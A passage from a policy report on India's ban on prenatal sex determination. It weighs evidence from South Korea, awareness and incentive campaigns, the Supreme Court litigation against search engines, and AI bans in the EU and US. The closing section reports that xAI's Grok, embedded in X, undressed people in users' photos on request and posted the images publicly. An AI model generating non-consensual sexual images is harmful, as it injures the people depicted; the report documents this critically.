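In a later summary of their work, Dasgupta and Sharma put more weight on family size. After the ban, a birth in any given year became 0.7 percentage points more likely in families whose first child was a girl than in those whose first was a boy. In families with a firstborn girl, deaths before the age of five rose by about a quarter of the average rate, among boys as well as girls. Rastogi and Sharma, whose study shares an author with this one, found no effect on family size. But they excluded all mothers who had children both before and after 1996, the mothers most likely to have kept trying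 for a son when testing became harder.

Evidence from periods when sex selection became easier makes it more plausible that the ban harmed some girls. When Taiwan legalised abortion in the mid-1980s, the share of boys at birth rose and the excess deaths of young girls fell by about a quarter, according to research that Nandi cites. In India, the spread of ultrasound narrowed the gaps between boys and girls in breastfeeding and vaccination. If girls fared better because more of the daughters born were wanted, a ban that worked should have had some of the opposite effect. The size of that effect in India is still uncertain.

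### Who could pay

Varsha Deshpande, a lawyer who has exposed many illegal clinics, told Mishra and Jain that a test costs as little as 5,000 rupees in the countryside and up to 200,000 in cities. A ban that sellers can evade raises the price like a tax, because the doctor charges for the risk and the agent takes a share. Families who can afford the total still get the test.

This fits the finding that the ban raised the share of girls only in the poorer three-fifths of households. Within that group, the chance that a later child was a girl rose by more than 6 percentage points in villages, in families with a firstborn girl relative to those with a firstborn boy, but did not rise in towns. Rastogi and Sharma point out that the doctors qualified to scan worked mostly in towns, and that officials watched government clinics more closely than private ones. These births date from before 2003.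 Since then, cheap portable scanners may have weakened the ban's effect in villages, where it was strongest, by making the test available there.

If richer parents evade the ban and keep selecting sons while poorer parents cannot, more girls grow up in poor households, and girls' average schooling falls even if no parent treats a daughter worse. Rastogi and Sharma adjusted for household wealth, so this should not explain their schooling result. But their own explanation is hard to reconcile with the results for the second-richest fifth of households. The ban did not change the sex of children born there, yet the gap between boys and girls in entering university widened by 4.9 points, more than in any other fifth. Because the ban did not lead to extra unwanted girls in those families, at least part of the schooling gap probably had another cause.

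## Would sex selection have fallen without a ban?

In 1990 South Korean parents had 116.5 boys for every 100 girls, according to Asia Economy's *From "Sons, Sons" to "Daughters Are Best"*. That is about 858 girls per 1,000 boys, a worse ratio than India's today. By 2022 the ratio was back to normal, at 104.7 boys per 100 girls. South Korea also banned sex determination, but the usual explanation for its recovery is that Koreans stopped wanting sons so badly. If that was enough there, India's ratio might also recover without the Act, and without the harm the Act may have done to some girls.

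### South Korea's ban, 1987 to 2024

The South Korean government banned sex tests on fetuses in 1987, with penalties of up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 10,000 dollars, according to Das Gupta. In 1990 the health ministry suspended the licences of eight doctors convicted of performing the tests, which made national news, and in 1994 the government stepped up enforcement again. South Korea is small and regulates its health sector closely, so the ban was easier to enforce than India's. Abortion was also a crime except in a few cases, such as rape or a danger to the mother's life, but the authorities seldom enforced that law. Based on a survey of clinics, there were an estimated 79 abortions for every 100 live births in 2005.

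Many parents still got their sons. They selected most heavily at the third birth, often after two daughters. The ratio among third children shows how often, because abortions of female fetuses reduce the number of girls born and leave the number of boys unchanged:

share of female fetuses aborted = 1 − 105 ÷ (boys born per 100 girls)

Yi (2023), in *Preference for sons over daughters no longer case in Korea*, gives the ratios for third children.

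| Year | Boys per 100 girls, third children | Share of female fetuses aborted |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 209.7 | 50% |
| 2000 | 143.6 | 27% |
| 2014 | 106.7 | 2% |
| 2022 | 105.4 | under 1% |

Six years after the ban, parents were aborting about half of the girls they conceived in third pregnancies. In 2002 the figure for third and later births was still about a quarter.

Meanwhile, Koreans were changing their minds about daughters. In a 1992 survey, 58 per cent preferred a son and 10 per cent a daughter. By 2025 South Korea ranked first among surveyed countries for preferring daughters, according to Asia News Network's *Every parent needs a daughter*. Das Gupta notes that son preference fell quickly in surveys before the sex ratio began to improve. The 1989 family law gave daughters equal inheritance rights, and a 2005 law let women head a family and pass on their surname. The government also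 ran posters and television spots, including one from the family planning campaigns of the 1970s and 1980s that showed a father happy with two daughters and no son (Das Gupta 2021).

If preference was already falling in the 1980s, it is odd that the ratio got worse until the 1990s. Chung and Das Gupta (2007), in *The Decline of Son Preference in South Korea*, explain this by better technology. Selection depends on two things multiplied together:

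share of girls aborted = share of parents who would abort a girl × share of those parents who can

Suppose 60 per cent of couples expecting a third child would abort a girl, but only 20 per cent of those willing can get a test and an abortion. Couples then abort 12 per cent of the girls. If ultrasound raises access to 60 per cent while son preference weakens and the share willing falls to 45 per cent, they abort 27 per cent, more than twice as many.

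### Why the lack of a rebound proves little

South Korea ended its ban in two steps. In 2008 the Constitutional Court of Korea ruled on complaints from a father whose obstetrician had refused to tell him the sex of the fetus, and from an obstetrician who had lost a licence for telling parents. *Case on the Prohibition of Revealing the Sex of a Fetus* (2008) accepted the ban's purpose but objected to applying it late in pregnancy, when an abortion was no longer possible. According to Fox News, the judges also doubted that the sex ratio was still a serious social problem. Legislators responded in 2009 by allowing doctors to reveal the sex after 32 weeks.

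In February 2024 the court struck down the rest of the ban by six votes to three, according to The Korea Times' *Fetus gender test ban before 32 weeks of pregnancy ruled unconstitutional* (2024). The majority thought the ban was not an appropriate way to protect fetuses and restricted parents too much. Asia Economy's *Pink?* reports that the National Assembly deleted the provision in December 2024 by 280 votes to none, with six abstentions.

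Until 2024, South Korea barred doctors from revealing a fetus's sex early enough for parents to choose an abortion because of it. Das Gupta writes that the country lifted its ban in 2008 and that the sex ratio did not rise afterwards, but the 2008 ruling only let doctors reveal the sex in about the last eight weeks of pregnancy. By 2024 the ratio had been normal for more than a decade and many Koreans wanted daughters, so the ban could have ended without a rebound even if it had once been very effective.

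The multiplication above explains why. Suppose a ban cuts access from 60 to 40 per cent. If 45 per cent of couples would abort a girl, the ban lowers the share of girls aborted from 27 to 18 per cent. If only 5 per cent would, it lowers the share from 3 to 2 per cent. A ban can therefore have a large effect in the middle of the decline and almost none at the end.

The timing is also consistent with the ban having helped. Lee and Smith (2018), in *Fertility Behaviors in South Korea*, treat screening and abortion as widely available between 1985 and 1995 and as prohibited afterwards. By that dating, the law had little effect for its first eight years, and the sex ratio began to fall at about the time enforcement tightened. The ban's effect is hard to measure, however, because the government's media campaign against sex selection also began in the mid-1990s. The ban also applied to the whole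 country at once, so no region can serve as a comparison the way Maharashtra does in India.

Writers have therefore credited the recovery to different causes. Population Council and CREHPA's *Gender-Biased Sex Selection and unbalanced sex ratios at birth in South Asia* (2015) attributes it to a combination of enforcement, benefits for girls and community campaigns. *Gendercide*, an article in The Economist, doubts that crackdowns did much to return ratios to normal in several countries. Edlund and Lee (2013), in *Son Preference, Sex Selection and Economic Development*, question whether son preference had vanished. They found that the link between parents' status and their share of sons had reversed over 60 years, and took this as a sign that some parents still chose sons even though the national average looked almost normal.

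Korea provides good evidence that a ban with real penalties did not stop parents who remained determined to choose their child's sex. The evidence can't show how many less determined parents gave up.

### Save daughters, educate daughters

India's largest attempt to reduce demand for sex selection began in January 2015, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi launched Beti Bachao Beti Padhao ("save daughters, educate daughters") in Haryana. The programme ran radio jingles, television spots, text messages and exhibition vans, and encouraged villages to celebrate the birth of girls. The government also told local officials to register every pregnancy, monitor the sex ratio at birth and run stings on clinics. The programme started in 100 districts, added 61 in 2016 and covered the country by 2018.

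The ministry responsible for Beti Bachao Beti Padhao commissioned an evaluation from NCAER, a Delhi research institute. *An Evaluation of India's Beti Bachao Beti Padhao Scheme* (2020) surveyed 816 households in 14 states and found that 88 per cent had heard of the programme and 83 per cent could name at least one of its aims. It also cited health ministry data in which the sex ratio at birth rose from 923 girls per 1,000 boys in 2015–16 to 931 in 2018–19, and called the rise highly encouraging.

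But knowing a slogan does not show that people have changed their behaviour, and people who know it also know which answers the interviewer hopes to hear. The eight-point rise was measured without a comparison group. The same evaluation reports that the ratio improved in 212 of 405 districts (52 per cent) between 2016–17 and 2018–19, roughly what one would expect if each district's ratio were changing at random.

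Dasgupta and Sharma (2022), in *Shifting gendered social norms*, designed a better test using the staggered start of the programme and birth histories from about 446,000 mothers between 2011 and 2020. After the programme reached a district, the chance that a birth was a girl rose by 1.6 percentage points more in families with a firstborn girl than in families with a firstborn boy.

Girls in families with a firstborn girl also fared better. The gap between boys and girls narrowed by 0.7 percentage points in first-month deaths, by about a month and a half in breastfeeding, and by 1.5 to 3.2 percentage points in coverage for several vaccines. Dasgupta and Sharma conclude that the media campaign caused the improvement, because their earlier study found that the ban alone left girls worse off. Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison spans about twenty years in which Indian health care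 changed greatly.

Their other results suggest that policing accounted for much of the change in births. Women's stated ideal share of sons did not change between the two survey rounds, and families with a firstborn girl became more likely to have another baby. If the campaign had persuaded parents to be content with daughters, those families should have had fewer children. Parents have more when they still want a son and can no longer select one. A reasonable reading is that stricter enforcement produced the extra girls and the campaign, or better health services, improved their care. The data cannot confirm this, because every district in the programme received both the publicity and the policing.

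A July 2024 paper looked at schooling, the second half of the programme's slogan. According to BehanBox's *Beti Bachao Beti Padhao Has Not Caused Any Significant Shifts*, it compared districts with and without the programme over three years and found no effect on girls' enrolment, grade completion, learning or the money parents spent on their education. This does not contradict the health results, since years of secondary school cost parents far more than breastfeeding a daughter for longer. More than half of the programme's spending went on media and advocacy, but parents and teachers pointed to long journeys and missing toilets, which advertising cannot fix.

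### Incentives that backfired

Paying parents to have daughters, a seemingly more direct way to raise demand for them, can increase sex selection if the scheme also rewards small families. *The perils of tackling skewed sex ratios through a crackdown*, an article by Dasgupta and Sharma for CEDA, Ashoka University's data centre, describes a 2018 study by the economist S. Anukriti of a government scheme that rewarded couples both for having fewer children and for having girls. Sex-selective abortion went up because couples who insisted on a son took the reward for a small family and made sure that their only child was a boy.

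This result arose because, without selection, having one child instead of two roughly doubles a couple's risk of having no son, to 49 per cent, and the payment for a daughter was too small to make up for that.

Inheritance reform has had mixed effects too. Das Gupta cites research showing that stronger inheritance rights for Indian daughters increased their schooling within a few years. But the CEDA article cites a study by Bhalotra, Brulé and Roy that found reform also increased the abortion of female fetuses. Parents may have feared that a daughter would take family land into her husband's household. South Korea made a similar change in 1989 with no sign of this effect, though so much else was changing there that it would be hard to see.

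Pensions look more promising, since many parents want a son to support them in old age. An early evaluation of China's rural pension programme, which Das Gupta cites, found a measurable effect on the sex ratio at birth. Srinivas Goli, a demographer quoted by BehanBox, argues that India needs a similar programme because awareness campaigns will achieve little while parents depend on sons.

### The argument for repeal

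Some Indian doctors want to abandon the ban. In October 2024 R. V. Asokan, then president of the Indian Medical Association, called for prenatal sex determination to be legal, so that the authorities could identify female fetuses and make sure they were born. Maneka Gandhi, then minister for women and child development, had suggested something similar in 2016. Doctors would record the sex at the scan, and health workers would follow each pregnancy to its end. The proposal would shift suspicion from the doctor who does the scan to the family that makes the decision, and doctors would no longer face prison over Form F paperwork.

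Women's groups and officials have objected to such proposals, mainly because of how tracking would affect pregnant women. Abortion is legal on several grounds, so an official who learned that a woman had aborted a female fetus would have to decide whether her stated reason was the real one. Husbands and in-laws would also know the sex, so a woman who wanted to keep a daughter would no longer be protected by their not knowing.

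Miscarriage would make the task even harder. India registered about 12 million births of girls in 2024. If 2 per cent of pregnancies that pass the twelfth week end in miscarriage or stillbirth, about 250,000 women a year would lose a girl naturally, compared with the roughly 440,000 girls missing because of sex selection. More than a third of the women whom officials questioned would be grieving a natural loss. Couples could also avoid the register by using an early blood test.

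The doctors are right that the present system punishes clerical errors and misses most tests, but their alternative would require far more work from the same health departments. Even China monitored only second pregnancies, and parents selected the sex of their first child instead. India could adopt South Korea's 2009 compromise, which would take less work, and let doctors reveal the sex late in pregnancy. That would satisfy ordinary curiosity, but it would not help a doctor accused over paperwork from an early scan.

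### Holding a line while preferences change

The best evidence that access matters comes from Taiwan, where the share of boys rose after the government legalised abortion while parents still strongly wanted sons. A government that repealed a ban under similar conditions could therefore expect more sex selection, if the ban had been restricting access. India's ban probably restricted access slightly, mostly for poorer families.

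Son preference seems to be weakening in India. BehanBox reports that the share of people who want more sons than daughters fell from 41 per cent in 1992–93 to 15 per cent in 2019–21, yet the sex ratio at birth barely changed, from 906 in 2011 to 907 in 2020. Cheaper scans and smaller families may have offset the fall in demand, as better technology once did in South Korea. The survey measure also overstates the decline, because it leaves out couples who want one of each but may abort a second girl.

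A partly effective ban is most useful while many parents still want to choose their child's sex but the number who do is falling each year. The ban cannot cause that decline, and if preferences don't change, the state has to enforce it indefinitely against people who keep finding ways around it. The sex ratio at birth among the families with the strongest motive to select is a better guide to when a country can safely drop the ban than the national average or an opinion poll. In South Korea, those were families having a third child, and the sex ratio for third births reached the normal range in 2014, ten years before the Assembly repealed the law.

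## What happened when the ban was applied to search engines?

In 2008 the campaigner Sabu Mathew George petitioned India's Supreme Court against Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, alleging that they were carrying advertisements for sex determination, which section 22 of the Act forbids in any medium. According to the Court's final judgment, *Dr. Sabu Mathew George versus Union of India and others* (2017), he wanted the government to block the offending sites and the companies to post the Court's directions on the front pages of their search engines.

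Like an ultrasound scanner, a search engine has many uses, and the forbidden one is a tiny part of the total. But officials had to supervise about 50,000 registered users of ultrasound, while the petition named three companies, each of which could change what all its Indian users saw.

### What a search company can block

Advertisers pay to appear on a search page and submit their wording to the search company, which can check and refuse it before anyone sees it. The ordinary results link to pages that a program has indexed, written by people who have no contract with the company. The company can remove a page from those results, but anyone who types its address can still open it.

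Blocking a search term is much cruder, because the company shows nothing to anyone who types a phrase such as "gender test", whatever that person wanted to know. A milder version keeps the results but removes the phrase from auto-complete, the suggestions that appear as someone types.

### From advertisements to "auto block"

The Supreme Court of India began with paid advertisements. On 28 January 2015, more than six years after George filed his petition, it told the companies to withdraw any that broke section 22 and to stop accepting them. The Solicitor General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, wanted to go further. He listed twenty phrases and said the companies could filter them, or the government could block the pages if the companies supplied the addresses.

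By May, George's lawyer, Sanjay Parikh, had found an advertisement from a fertility clinic in Dubai that offered couples a boy or a girl with "100% accuracy". The Supreme Court of India gave the companies a week to remove such material. Yahoo's lawyer then raised the harder case of search suggestions. When a thousand people type "boy or girl", he said, the search engine picks up the phrase by itself, and this is difficult to stop. The judges took the provisional view that these suggestions also broke the Act, although nobody had paid for them.

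One of the companies' two defences was that section 22 bans only advertisements, which they said are commercial messages. But the section's definition includes any "notice, circular, label, wrapper or any other document", as well as representations made by smoke or gas. The government read this to cover any message that leads to sex determination, paid or not.

The three companies also argued that they only carried what other people had written. In Shreya Singhal v. Union of India (2015), the Supreme Court of India had held that an intermediary, a company that carries other people's content, must remove material only after a court order or a government notification. Otherwise, companies such as Google or Facebook would have to judge millions of requests themselves. In July 2016 the Court answered that the three companies could not break Indian law "in the name of intermediaries".

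That September the government produced a list of 42 phrases and proposed a remedy it called "auto block", under which the search engines would show no prohibited content, whatever the user typed. The companies said they could act on a page only after someone told them about it. The Supreme Court of India found this "difficult to accept" and directed the companies to set up their own procedure.

Google, Microsoft and Yahoo India had agreed to show a warning above the results of relevant searches and remove the listed phrases from auto-complete, but none would put the Court's order on its home page. Google and Microsoft maintained that the law did not cover ordinary search results. Yahoo India added that it did not run yahoo.com, which belonged to its American parent, or control DuckDuckGo, a separate search engine that carried ads supplied through Yahoo. Scroll.in reported the government's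 account that searches for 22 listed terms would return no information at all, but the companies promised much less in their written replies.

### The complaints body and the expert panels

On 16 November 2016 Parikh told the judges that users could still find pages on a "gender test with baking soda" and a gender test by skin darkening. Neither phrase was on the list. Baking soda can't reveal the sex of a fetus, but a couple who believed the test might still end a pregnancy because of its result.

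The Supreme Court of India left the meaning of "advertisement" for later debate. In the interim, it ordered the government to set up a Nodal Agency to receive complaints from the public and pass them to the search engines, which then had 36 hours to delete the material. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare formally set up the agency in January 2017, according to the ministry's *Public Notice*.

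In February 2017 the judges ordered each company to appoint an "In-House Expert Body" to delete, without waiting for a complaint, anything that broke the letter or spirit of section 22. When in doubt, the experts were to ask the Nodal Agency. At that hearing Microsoft's lawyer argued that some pages Parikh had found were not violations because their wording was not on the government's list, a predictable argument when an offence is defined by a list of phrases.

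Two months later Parikh objected to a page about sex determination that came up in a search for "Medical Tourism In India". The companies replied that the search was innocent and that the page's author had chosen the offending words. The Supreme Court of India recorded their promise to block whatever the agency reported, and said people could still search for medical tourism as long as the content did not defeat section 22. The order kept the experts but relied mainly on notice, as the companies had wanted from the start.

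On 13 December 2017, after nearly a decade of litigation, the Court closed the case without ever deciding whether an ordinary search result can be an advertisement. It told the agency, a government expert committee, the companies and Parikh's team to meet within six weeks and find a solution, but said it had no opinion on what that should be. The committee met on 24 January 2018, the last day allowed, according to the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Pre-Natal Sex Determination* (2018).

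### What else the blocks would hide

The government's list included "prenatal diagnostic" and "gender test". A woman who wants to know about a lawful test for Down's syndrome might well search for "prenatal diagnostic". The Act's title contains "Pre-Natal Diagnostic" and "Sex Selection", so a filter that hid every result for such phrases could hide the law itself and the work of people campaigning against sex selection.

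The Internet Freedom Foundation accused the Court of undermining free expression online in its *Statement of concern on the Sabu Mathew George Case* (2017). Vasudevan and Gurumurthy, who write for the Indian research group IT for Change, report that critics faulted the earlier orders for not separating advertisements from ordinary results. The orders also give the author of a removed page no right to a hearing.

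Google made the broadest version of the argument in an affidavit. It pointed out that information about murder and bombing is widely available although both are illegal, and it argued that the constitutional right to free expression includes a right to know. The Solicitor General immediately objected that this contravened section 22, and Google's lawyer promised a clarification, according to the Supreme Court of India. Google's point is a good argument against blocking search terms, because a word filter cannot distinguish a clinic's customers from its critics, but it is a weak argument against removing a clinic's sales page.

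In another case, the Delhi High Court held that "auto block" applies only to the prenatal sex-determination Act, according to Mondaq's *The Doctrine of Auto Block*. Companies therefore did not have to build similar filters for every other Indian law.

### Ten complaints

The agency's log, which the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare published, covers February to early December 2017 and contains ten complaints. Officials judged six to be violations, dismissed two and could not decide on the other two. One of the undecided complaints concerned material in Marathi, the main language of Maharashtra. Staff had put it through Google's translation tool, which translated it word by word and lost the meaning.

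The two dismissed complaints were about a book on Amazon that argued for legalising sex determination and a naturopath's article on research findings. The staff could evidently tell an opinion from an advertisement, which is not possible with a list of blocked phrases.

Two of the six violations, a Facebook page and a video, disappeared. The web addresses of three others stayed in the search results, although YouTube had blocked a video in two of those cases. George himself reported the sixth in the last days of the log, and his complaint had only been forwarded.

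The same file includes a record of removals that appears to be Google's. The company disabled six of seven YouTube videos, a YouTube channel and three web addresses, each the day after it received the request, whereas a prosecution takes years. But the blocks applied only in India, and the company gave no reason for leaving the seventh video up.

That November, Parikh told the Court that the mechanism was not working. LiveLaw's *Search Engines Have The Expertise To Stop Ads For Sex Selection Tests* (2017) reports his complaint that Google had blocked videos on YouTube but not the other web addresses the agency sent. He added that when Google did remove a result, a notice at the bottom of the page linked to Lumen, a public archive of removal requests, where users could find the address.

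He also used Google's own figures against it. Google had rejected more than 428 million advertisements in 2014, over seven million of them from pharmacies without the proper accreditation, and its systems had caught most of them without a complaint. Such systems can surely keep out paid advertisements for sex determination, but it's less clear that they would work on ordinary pages, which nobody submits for approval. The Quint reported that the Solicitor General told the Court that officials could not keep watch over "such a huge, huge virtual world".

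The government does not seem to have published a count of complaints or removals since. In the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Gender Prediction on Social Media Platform* (2024), the minister answered a question in Parliament about gender-prediction videos by listing the agency, the in-house experts and the public notices, but gave no figures. In August 2026 the agency had one internet monitoring expert and a vacant post for a data entry operator, according to the National Institute of Health and Family Welfare's *PC and PNDT*. The agency now looks for violations itself as well as waiting for complaints, but one person cannot check much of the internet in all of India's languages.

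Nobody appears to have measured whether applying the ban to search engines reduced the number of sex-determination tests. Parikh said that India had lost at least five million girls before birth while the case went on, and he wanted the companies to pay. But agents and middlemen also bring in customers, and there is no estimate of how many families started with an online search.

Deleting advertisements may even make enforcement harder, because they are one of the few parts of this trade that officials can see. A Facebook video led officials to the network in Karnataka, and online offers of scanners led officials in Rajasthan to the seller in Jaipur. Parikh recognised this and reminded the judges that in a related case the companies had agreed to hand over information about offenders so that the state could prosecute them.

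### AI that reads scans

The Act does not mention AI, but officials have already ruled on two similar questions, which came before the Central Supervisory Board in January 2018 (Ministry of Health and Family Welfare, *Minutes of the 26th Meeting of the Central Supervisory Board*, 2018).

Eye doctors in Pune wanted to use ultrasound without registering, since their machines cannot show a fetus. An expert committee rejected a blanket exemption because a basic eye scanner can be upgraded and may accept other probes. Haryana, Tamil Nadu and Andhra Pradesh asked whether rural hospitals could send scans electronically to a specialist elsewhere. The board decided this would "rampantly increase" misuse and left the rules unchanged. An AI program that reads scans does the distant specialist's job, but there is no medical licence to revoke if it is misused.

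Regulators seem to have followed the same logic with AI. South First's *When ultrasounds go 8K, India's sex-selection ban faces new test* (2026) reports that authorities have approved software that turns a blurry fetal scan into a lifelike portrait, because vendors restrict it to the face, hands and upper body. But Bharadwaj KSS, whose company Endimension makes AI for X-rays and other scans, says regulators told him that software that diagnoses from ultrasound is "not allowed at all right now". This is one founder's account, and there may be no published rule behind it.

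He explains that developers train such systems on collections of scans that include the sex of the fetus, so a program built to find heart defects may also have learned to recognise boys. He argues that a program can only give the outputs it was designed to give. That is roughly right for a finished product that reports only heart defects, but someone with a copy of the underlying model could retrain it to report the sex.

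If his account is correct, India has banned the tool itself here, not just a use of it. It could do so with little disruption because few doctors yet depended on diagnostic AI, whereas ultrasound was already part of ordinary care by 1994. The burden falls on places without specialists, in a country with roughly 20,500 radiologists. According to ThePrint, the hospital association that wants software to mask the fetus's sex argues that this would let trained technicians make up for the shortage.

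Officials have said very little in public about general-purpose models. In October 2025 the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare (2025) met with online platforms to discuss section 22 and "misuse of new technologies", but did not name AI. Later that month the health minister cited portable devices and online advertisements as examples of digital-era challenges, according to the Press Information Bureau. There seems to be no official statement on chatbots that answer questions about fetal sex.

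The law could apply to general-purpose AI in two ways. If a user asks where to get a test, the government's broad reading of section 22 would probably cover a helpful answer, while the search companies' narrow reading would not. The Court left that dispute open. If a user uploads a scan and asks whether it shows a boy, the ban on communicating the sex of the fetus "in any other manner" might apply to the AI company, but it is unclear whether a court would treat the software's reply as the company's own communication.

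Most parents would have few useful images to upload. Mohammed Zeeshan Ali, a radiologist, told South First that he makes sure the printed images he gives patients do not show the genitals. A model that can interpret scans would be more useful to an unqualified operator like the one in the Maharashtra cattle shed, who can produce an image of the fetus but may not know how to read it.

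## Which uses of general-purpose AI are banned, and are the bans enforced?

India's government has not said whether its ban on prenatal sex determination covers a chatbot that reads a scan. Legislators in Europe and the United States have written bans specifically for AI, and the companies that provide AI models have added their own. Most of these rules are less than two years old. Some punish the company that makes a system, some the business that uses it, and some the person who types the request.

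### Europe's prohibited practices

The longest list of banned uses is in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws and helps enforce them, first proposed banning subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, some kinds of social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or character) and live biometric identification by police in public places. Civil-society groups played an important part in lengthening the list, according to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). The final Act also bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, predicting from someone's profile whether they will commit a crime, scraping the internet for photos to build face-recognition databases, and using biometric data to infer traits such as political views or sexual orientation. Several of these bans have exceptions.

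Some of the practices need special equipment, such as a network of cameras, but others need only a general-purpose model. For example, a landlord could paste applicants' social media posts into a chatbot and ask it to rank the applicants by trustworthiness.

The AI Act distinguishes providers, who put an AI system on the market, from deployers, who use one in their work. An employer who has a chatbot rate the moods of staff in recorded meetings is a deployer and breaks Article 5 even if the chatbot's provider has done nothing wrong. The definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so Article 5 does not apply to a teenager using AI at home, though national criminal law may.

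These prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later the Commission issued non-binding guidelines with examples, described in Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025). A company that breaches the prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 85, reprinted in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the national authority.

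In many countries, people had no obvious authority to complain to. Member states had to designate authorities by 2 August 2025, but by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Commission's AI Office gained its powers to investigate and fine on 2 August 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). No authority appears to have fined anyone under Article 5 in the 22 months since it took effect. India's Act also went almost unenforced for its first five years, until the Supreme Court intervened.

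### The 2026 ban on sexual images

The newest prohibitions respond to "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a nude one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, added two prohibitions to Article 5. One covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity made without that person's explicit consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026.

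The maker of a system breaks the new rule if the system is intended to produce such material, or if it foreseeably and repeatedly does so without significant technical modification and the maker has not put reasonable safeguards in place. A business that uses the system breaks the rule only if it sets out to make such material. The regulation's preamble adds that makers may still develop the technical ability to generate images, so the rule remains a ban on a use, but it also gives makers a duty to prevent that use.

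India, by contrast, has never required scanner manufacturers to design machines that hide the sex of the fetus. The European standard is more forgiving than the one for Indian doctors, whom the law presumes guilty if a form is incomplete. Under the preamble, an AI company's safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. The company must also respond when users find ways around its safeguards.

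The definition covers only exposed genitals, buttocks and breasts, and sexual acts. It leaves out realistic pictures of a partly undressed person whose intimate parts are covered, cartoons, and edits that merely brighten an existing intimate picture. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how to interpret these rules, and Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the public can comment until 8 January 2027.

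*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, accepts that the harm is real but objects that legislators rushed the prohibitions through instead of using the AI Act's existing procedure for revising Article 5. It also points out that companies may still export systems that are illegal to sell in the EU.

Who enforces the new rule depends on who made the system. The AI Office alone supervises systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, as well as any system embedded in a very large platform or search engine. National authorities handle most other makers and most businesses that use AI. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban (The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026)). That gap matters little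 for the largest AI companies, but it may make enforcement less likely against a small nudification app built on someone else's model.

### What American law forbids

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, is the main federal ban in the United States. It criminalizes knowingly publishing an intimate image of someone without consent, whether the image is real or synthetic. The criminal provision took effect at once. Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that host users' content must also let people report such images, and must remove an image and its duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request. A platform that fails to do so faces a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

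The law punishes the person who posts the image and the platform that leaves it up. It does not ban making an image and keeping it private, or merely selling the tool.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces platforms' duties, has had to work around this. It opened a complaints website on the day enforcement began (FTC, 2026) and has sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools. In the letters, staff alleged under the Take It Down Act that victims had no way to request the removal of images, but did not object under the Act to the tools themselves. According to the FTC template, this is not a formal finding. A company could apparently meet the objection by adding a removal form and keep selling its tool, although the letters also warn that the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices.

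*Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, published by NCOSE, an American campaign group that lobbied for the law, describes the first seizures of web domains under the law's criminal provisions. There seems to be no public record yet of a civil penalty against a platform.

In August 2025, Illinois banned the use of AI to conduct therapy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* is meant to protect people from unqualified providers of therapy, "including unregulated artificial intelligence systems". Nobody may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Baker Botts' *Illinois Enacts First-in-the-Nation Guardrails on AI Therapy* explains that the professional may use AI for scheduling, billing, keeping records and similar support, but not for the therapeutic conversation itself. The law exempts religious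 counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy.

In Illinois, companies that offer AI therapy are liable, as are therapists who hand a session over to a machine, but clients are not. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate suspected violations and impose fines of up to $10,000 (IDFPR (2025)). Particle's *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban* reports that enforcement starts from public complaints, and that Ash Therapy, an AI therapy app, blocked users in Illinois until it was clearer what the law required. No fine seems to be on public record, so the known effect is that one company withdrew.

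Two months before Illinois passed its law, Nevada passed one that forbids companies to claim that an AI system can provide professional mental health care. Utah lets companies offer mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that the user is talking to a machine.

### The companies' own rules

Providers ban uses through the terms that users accept. OpenAI and Google both forbid people to make sexual images of others without consent. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 also bans tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, unless a licensed professional is involved. Only users can break these rules, and providers usually enforce them by refusing the request or closing the account. Some providers publish figures on the accounts they close, but outsiders cannot check how many violations the company missed.

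Each provider also decides how strictly to enforce its own rules. The policy of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, forbids using its technology for "causing harm or engaging in abusive activity", according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Yet for several weeks around the start of 2026, its chatbot Grok edited photographs to make people appear undressed for almost anyone who asked.

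### Grok, December 2025 to December 2026

xAI had built Grok into X, Musk's social network, where users can summon it by mentioning its name in a post. In late December 2025 X added a feature that let them edit pictures with simple requests such as "put her in a bikini". Musk promoted it by posting a picture of himself in one. Users began to reply to women's photographs with requests to undress them, and Grok posted the results in public, where the women and everyone else could see them.

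Two groups of researchers measured how often this happened, and a newspaper made its own estimate.

AI Forensics, a European research organisation, collected images that Grok made on X between 25 December and 1 January. About half showed people in minimal attire. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* found that 95 per cent of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to other people's posts, and that 83 per cent of the people making requests appeared to be men. Users did not need any trick to get round a filter. Newswav's *‘Abusive’ AI undressing trend is taking over X*, an early report on the same work, said that about 2 per cent of the images showed people who looked 18 or younger.

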